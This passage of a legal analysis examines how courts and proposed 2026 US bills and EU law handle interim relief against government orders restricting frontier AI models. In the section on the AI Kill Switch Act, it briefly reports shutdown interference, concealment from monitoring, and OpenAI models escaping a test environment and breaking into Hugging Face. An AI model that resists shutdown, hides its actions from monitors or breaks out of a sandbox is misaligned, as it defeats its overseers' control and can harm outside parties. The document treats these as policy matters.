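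The finding might also bind companies other than the developer, since the Secretary could order cloud companies not to run any model in the class. A developer that sued would then need an order letting its cloud provider run the model, even if the provider was not a party to the case. WilmerHale points to the same difficulty in the Texas dispute, where the rules governed how insurers calculated a figure that the doctors wanted changed. A judge in the AI case could still protect one developer by naming its model in the order, so complete relief would not require lifting the restriction for the whole class.

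### Freeing one developer or all five

Relief limited to the plaintiff can distort competition. If the judge frees one developer on March 10, it can use its model for 81 days while its four rivals wait. If each company's model would let its staff work 1.5 times as fast, the rivals fall 27 days behind because the plaintiff sued first, even if their models are safer.

The rivals would probably sue within days, but the first developer's victory would not settle their cases. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can generally argue an issue again after losing it to a different party, so a rival in another part of the country might lose on the same facts. In the Reuters article that The Straits Times carried, Levin said that some rules, such as those on food and car safety, make no sense when they bind only part of an industry. An AI threshold could bind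 only some developers, but it would protect the public poorly if the company that won had the most capable model.

Universal relief has the opposite weakness, because a Secretary with a fairly strong case could lose the whole rule to the one judge who disagreed. Suppose the five developers sue in five courts, and each judge has an independent 30 percent chance of suspending the rule. If any one judge can suspend it for everyone, the chance that at least one will do so is about 83 percent. The true figure would be lower, because real judges read each other's opinions and so their decisions are not independent.

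The balance of harms also depends on whose losses the judge counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer would lose $1 billion that it could not recover, the chance that the rule is unlawful is 60 percent, and each model put back into use adds $0.4 billion of expected harm to the public. In this example, the harm to the public counts whoever would win the case.

| Decision | Expected harm to the public | Plaintiff's expected wrongful loss | Other four developers' expected wrongful loss |
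|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a stay | None | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Free only the plaintiff | $0.4 billion | None | $2.4 billion |
| Free all five | $2 billion | None | None |

If the judge counts everyone's losses, freeing all five is best because losses total $2 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for freeing only the plaintiff and $3 billion for refusing. If the judge counts only the plaintiff's loss, freeing the plaintiff alone is best, at $0.4 billion, and freeing all five is by far the worst.

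The judge may consider the other developers' losses as part of the public interest, but should do so cautiously, because a company that has chosen not to sue may expect to lose little or may have decided that its model is unsafe to run. The judge could invite the other four to join the case within a week and bring evidence about their losses and safeguards. That would protect the companies that want protection without allowing the use of models whose developers have not asked for it.

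### Leaving a flawed finding in force

A judge who finds the rule unlawful at the end of the case may be able to send it back to the Secretary without cancelling it, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. Courts usually apply the test from *Allied-Signal*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit case about nuclear fees, and weigh the seriousness of the agency's mistake against the disruption of cancelling its decision. A mistake is more serious if it raises doubt about whether the agency chose correctly, and disruption matters more if the agency may soon make the same decision again. In *Allied-Signal*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might have been able to explain its fees, and cancelling them would have forced refunds that it might never have recovered.

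The same court applied this reasoning to a danger to the public in *North Carolina v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). In July it cancelled a power-plant pollution rule that had serious legal flaws. In December, after the agency and others asked it to reconsider, the court reinstated the rule until the agency could write a better one, because some protection was better than none. The replacement did not take effect until 2015.

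Judges can also cancel a decision because leaving it in force would be dangerous. In *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the Ninth Circuit found that the agency had approved an insecticide without adequate evidence about its effects on bees. The court cancelled the approval because it thought continued use risked more harm. A court reviewing a finding about AI capabilities could follow both cases by leaving a flawed restriction in force and cancelling a flawed permission.

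Remand without vacatur would suit an AI rule if the Secretary had good test results but had failed to explain why a particular score meant that a model could do research alone. It would suit a rule badly if Congress had never given him power over internal use, because a better explanation could not cure that. Unlike party-specific relief, it keeps even the winning plaintiff under the rule. If a judge frees only the plaintiff, the other four developers stay under the rule, but the plaintiff's model goes back into use however dangerous it is.

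Some judges think the APA does not let courts leave unlawful agency action in place. Under section 706, a court "shall" set aside such action. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice, but lower courts generally accept it in limited circumstances. In the Texas case, Judge Catharina Haynes and five colleagues thought the disputed payment rules were lawful. To the extent the majority disagreed, the six would have sent the case back to the district court instead of cancelling the rules. The majority upheld the cancellation.

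The Fifth Circuit majority was partly reassured because agencies could choose not to enforce the law against insurers that kept using their old figures. Enforcement discretion would not help the Secretary, because it lets him relax a restriction but not restore one that a court has cancelled. He would have to issue a new order, and the developers could use their models until he did.

Remand without vacatur can also leave an agency with little reason to hurry. Six years after the D.C. Circuit sent telephone-payment rules back to federal regulators for a proper legal justification, the regulators had not provided one and the rules were still in force. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the court set a deadline and said it would cancel the rules if the regulators missed it. A judge who left an AI restriction in place could set such a deadline from the start.

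A deadline would be essential for the 90-day order. If the developer won on May 1 and the judge sent the order back to the Secretary without a deadline, the developer would stay under it until it expired on May 30 and would gain nothing from winning. The judge could instead give the Secretary ten days to correct the explanation and cancel the order if the Secretary did not.

The government could also raise this remedy when the developer first asks for a stay. It would argue that the judge should not suspend the order on March 10 because the court would probably leave it in force even after finding it unlawful. The argument is strongest against a developer whose only good claim is that the Secretary explained himself badly. A developer that expects this argument should show that the mistake casts doubt on the finding itself, for instance with logs in which a person supplied the research question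 that the model was supposed to have chosen.

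## How bills in Congress and European Union law arrange interim relief

So far the developer's chances have depended mostly on rules that courts apply to every kind of dispute. Congress could write different rules for AI that determine whether the Secretary or the developer must go to court first, which of them must prove its case, and whether anyone may use the model while a judge decides. Four proposals from 2026 settle these points differently.

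| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who must go to court | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The developer | Suspended or restricted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened, such as one that killed 10 people or cost $100 million | The developer | Slowed, restricted or shut down |
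| American AI Security Act | A planned release of a powerful model | The developer, if it disputes the review | Unreleased for up to 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | The same figures as in the FRONTIER Act, but from fewer causes | The Commerce Department | In use until a judge suspends it |

### Two stages under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide an emergency order into two stages. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to warn the developer and let it respond or fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to do so. A provisional order could last at most 45 days.

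The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must give the developer everything the order was based on and must show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary may also appoint the hearing officer, so the developer does not get an independent judge.

Suppose the March 1 order is provisional and the developer asks for a hearing on March 2. The decision is due on April 1. If the Secretary upholds the order that day and issues a final one, the final order runs for 90 days, until June 30. The developer then loses its model for 121 days, and for the first 31 days no court can consider whether the testers misread their results. If he instead issues the final order on the provisional order's last day, the two stages last 135 days. He can then renew the final order for up to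 90 days at a time on new findings.

The deadlines can also help the developer. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any hearing the developer has requested. If he has not decided by April 15, the provisional order lapses, and he can't issue another without materially different facts. A developer could skip the hearing to try to reach court sooner, since the Secretary could then issue a final order after the ten days. But he would have no duty to hurry, and the developer would give up its only chance to make him carry the burden of proof.

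Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer that says it has met them. A company with a problem like Anthropic's in June, which a better filter could solve, might get its model back faster this way than through any court. It could not avoid the order by retraining the model, because an order also covers modified versions and later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

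### The bill's own test for a stay

The FRONTIER Act departs from the ordinary four-factor test. It bars courts from staying a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for some constitutional claims. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case. It may "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

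Judges normally apply those words at the end of an APA case. Under *Winter*, a developer with a 60 percent chance of proving the order unlawful can get interim relief if the balance of harms is in its favour, but under the bill the judge would apparently have to conclude that the order is unlawful before suspending it. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the filing and move as fast as it can, so the developer might get a very quick final judgment instead of a stay.

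The clause does not mention irreparable harm, which seems to help the developer. But the bill provides only that the court "may" stay an unlawful order, so the government could argue that judges keep their usual discretion to weigh public danger. If a court agreed, the developer would have to show both that the order is unlawful and that the balance of harms favors a stay.

To avoid the strict test, the developer might argue that a judge can "determine" something provisionally, as judges do whenever they predict who will win. It could also argue that the test does not cover injunctions, because it lists setting aside, limiting, suspending and staying an order but omits enjoining, a word that appears in the two clauses on jurisdiction. In *Nken* a limit on injunctions did not restrict stays, and the developer could argue that the reverse is also true. A judge would probably resist that reading,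 because an injunction with the same effect as a stay would make the test pointless.

The constitutional exception covers claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to argue that Congress can't let an official suspend a model without a prior hearing. A retaliation claim doesn't fit the exception well, because a company in Anthropic's position would be challenging one official's motives, not the statute. The company could still cite *Webster*, the CIA case, to argue that Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing its claim.

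The government would not need to prove irreparable harm to enforce its orders. If it showed that a developer had violated an order or was about to, the court would have to order compliance. The developer could not argue in its defense that a final order was invalid. Fines would run up to $10 million per violation per day. At one violation a day, defying a 90-day order would cost up to $900 million, well under the $3 billion that the developer was assumed to lose by obeying. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter defiance more than the fines.

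The bill would help developers a good deal by making this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the Washington court to block any other attempt. This would stop a Secretary from using export law to avoid the APA when restricting a model on that ground. But Lutnick justified the June directive by the risk of foreign military use, and a later Secretary could avoid the Act by giving a similar reason.

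The sponsors, three from each party according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), also want one national system. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the bill's limits on state regulation target safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would gain from those limits too, so the emergency power is partly a concession the industry would accept in exchange for fewer state rules.

### Orders after an incident

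The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a power that can be used only after an incident outside structured testing, so a test result could not trigger it. The incident could be a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from a monitoring system, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

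The bill's text is narrower than the description in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which presents it as covering models that the government deems too dangerous. Still, its category of "loss-of-control" incidents is broad enough to include many cases in which a model pursues a goal nobody intended. Unless the department changes the definition by rule, the bill covers only companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it probably would not cover the developer in the invented case if that developer had never released its model.

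A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary has not answered after five days, it counts as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not mention court stays, so the ordinary test from *Nken* would apply, along with the appellate rule that a challenger should normally ask the agency for a stay first.

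A stay would matter more under this bill than under the FRONTIER Act because this bill sets no end date for a shutdown. However, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so the judges could have someone examine the version that caused the incident even if the case took a year.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill suits that kind of event, but it would not address a model that showed dangerous capabilities in every test and had not yet caused any trouble. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) names supporters including ControlAI and Americans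 for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for stricter AI rules and have no models of their own that the bill could affect.

### A review with a deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, a developer would give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

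The deadline would give a developer some of the protection of a stay. If the agency were slow, the restriction would end without a court order. The deadline would offer much less protection if the agency finished on day 60 with a long list of demands. The developer could ask a court to suspend the recommendations, but the judge would then have to decide whether a suspended review counts as a missed one. If it doesn't, the developer still couldn't release its model after winning a stay.

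Rules of this kind also put pressure on the reviewers. To meet the deadline, an understaffed agency might issue broad recommendations that a court would later find poorly reasoned, or it might let a dangerous model through. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't take over the work because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He told reporters that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Since the bill concerns release, it would not stop the developer's own researchers from using the model during the review.

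### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of going to court on the government. Politico published the text on October 16, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that Commerce officials could not suspend a model themselves, even after finding an imminent danger. They would have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington to order the suspension. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

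The October draft borrows the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion but accepts only three causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic had included a fourth danger, AI that speeds up the development of AI, in the framework it published in June (Quartz, 2026). A Secretary worried only about automated research would therefore have no case under the draft unless he could link it to one of the draft's three causes.

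The draft could also change what the government has to prove. In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labour agency asking for a preliminary injunction must meet the ordinary four-factor test unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If that rule applied, Commerce, as the party asking for relief, would have to show that irreparable harm was likely, so evidence of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would not be enough. Commerce could reply that Congress chose a lower standard than "likely" when it wrote "foreseeable" and "imminent" into the law.

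Anthropic has an interest in this design. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it. In June, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models without asking a court, which the draft would have prevented. The draft would also impose duties on Anthropic that no federal law now imposes, including independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

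Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports harsher criticism from other safety advocates, who said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop and would let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws, but did not promise to change the requirement to ask a judge first.

### Which side should bear the delay

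The best argument for letting the Secretary act first is that some harms could occur before a court can hold a hearing. If the government had to ask a court first, the judge would need time to read the test report and hear the developer, whose researchers could use the model in the meantime. In an extreme case, a judge can issue a restraining order the same day without hearing the developer. But the judge would then be relying on the government's account alone, which removes much of the benefit of going to court.

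The argument for asking a judge first draws on events in 2026. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* criticizes the government for taking Fable 5 offline without any formal process over a claimed weakness in its safeguards. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk before anyone had written the supporting analysis. Officials who know they must show a judge their evidence that week have a reason to collect it before they act, and to drop the case if it is weak.

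The figures assumed earlier help compare the two. If the developer would lose $3 billion over 81 days, a ten-day wait for a judge costs it about $370 million. With a 60 percent chance that the order is unlawful, the expected wrongful loss is about $220 million. If the government has to ask first, the public faces ten days of danger instead. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, letting the government act first is better if those ten days would add more than about a 0.022 percent chance of it. That chance includes the danger in cases the government would lose as well as those it would win.

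A small but well-supported risk could pass that test, so requiring a judge's approval in every case seems too strict. But urgency justifies the Secretary acting alone only until a judge can reach a first view. That takes days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep most claims out of court for a month or more. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and then require a judge's approval to continue. The developer would risk a short wrongful suspension, and the Secretary would still have to defend his evidence while the facts were fresh.

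### Designation under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has especially powerful capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Officials do not need to test the model or predict 50 deaths for this presumption to apply.

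Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. One factor it considers is how autonomously the model works. A developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and it must offer new reasons.

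A designation resembles a reporting duty more than a ban. The model can stay available, but its developer has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report accidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that don't comply. That power is closer to the Secretary's order, but it applies to models on the European market. The Act's preamble suggests that the power usually won't cover a model used purely for a company's internal work, so the EU has no obvious equivalent of an order suspending internal research.

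### How EU judges treat urgency

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a developer that sues over a designation or a withdrawal remains bound by it unless the court suspends the decision, which it may do if circumstances require. Article 279 lets the court order any other interim measure it considers necessary. The president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, usually decides these requests alone and can briefly suspend a decision before the Commission has replied.

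The developer needs a reasonable legal argument, an urgent need for relief, and a balance of interests in its favour. The first requirement is easier to meet than its American counterpart, because the developer needs only one argument with some substance and doesn't have to show that it will probably win. Urgency is much harder to establish, because the developer must show that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court can give judgment.

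TikTok's owner failed on that point in *ByteDance v Commission*. The Commission had designated ByteDance a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest online platforms. ByteDance said that complying would reveal how TikTok builds profiles of its users, and that competitors would exploit the information. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the designation. He found that ByteDance had not shown a real risk that confidential information would get out, or that serious and irreparable harm would follow if it did.

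The court then decided the whole case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued, and ruled for the Commission. That was fast for the EU, but almost three times as long as the Secretary's 90-day order. An AI developer that objected to giving the Commission its test results would have the same difficulty as ByteDance in explaining how its rivals would get information that officials must keep secret.

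*Amazon v Commission* (2024) is more worrying for a developer, because Amazon proved its harm and still lost. The Commission had designated Amazon's store a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. The designation required Amazon, among other things, to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on the site and to offer shoppers recommendations that did not depend on profiling them. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended the duty to publish the archive but still required Amazon to compile it, a partial stay of the kind section 705 would also allow. He refused to suspend the duty on recommendations.

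The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the EU's highest court cancelled the suspension because the Commission had no chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then considered the request himself and accepted that Amazon had a reasonable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm if it had to publish the archive. But he found that Amazon had not shown that publication would threaten its existence or long-term development, and that a suspension might delay lawmakers' chosen protections for years. He refused the suspension because the public interest in those protections outweighed Amazon's interests. Amazon lost its main case in November 2025, more than two years after it sued.

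The reasoning resembles *Winter*, in which the Navy's need for training outweighed the harm to whales. If the interest in an advertising archive can outweigh proven harm to Amazon, the interest in preventing mass casualties could easily outweigh a developer's lost research time. A developer could try to distinguish Amazon's case by arguing that Amazon kept operating its store, while a company that must withdraw its only model might not survive until judgment.

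### Damages in Europe

EU judges usually don't treat lost money as irreparable, because Article 340 of the Treaty allows a company to claim compensation from the EU for unlawful acts. The developer's $3 billion loss supports its case for interim relief in US courts, where sovereign immunity generally rules out such a claim, but would do little to support it in EU courts. There, the developer would have to show that the loss threatened its survival before judgment. The court would normally consider the resources of the whole corporate group, so a laboratory with a rich parent company would struggle to show this.

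The right to compensation is weaker than this reasoning implies. A company must prove that the EU institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, and that the breach directly caused its loss. An ordinary mistake about a complicated technical question may not be serious enough. The delivery company UPS persuaded the EU courts to cancel a decision that had blocked its merger with a rival, TNT. UPS then sought more than €1.7 billion in compensation, but the General Court rejected the entire claim in 2022.

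A developer in Europe could therefore be refused a suspension because damages are available in principle, win its case two years later, and then fail to get the damages. An American developer has a better chance of interim relief but generally no claim for money afterwards. Neither the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would create such a claim, so a company that defeated an order under either would still bear its losses from the days it had obeyed the order.
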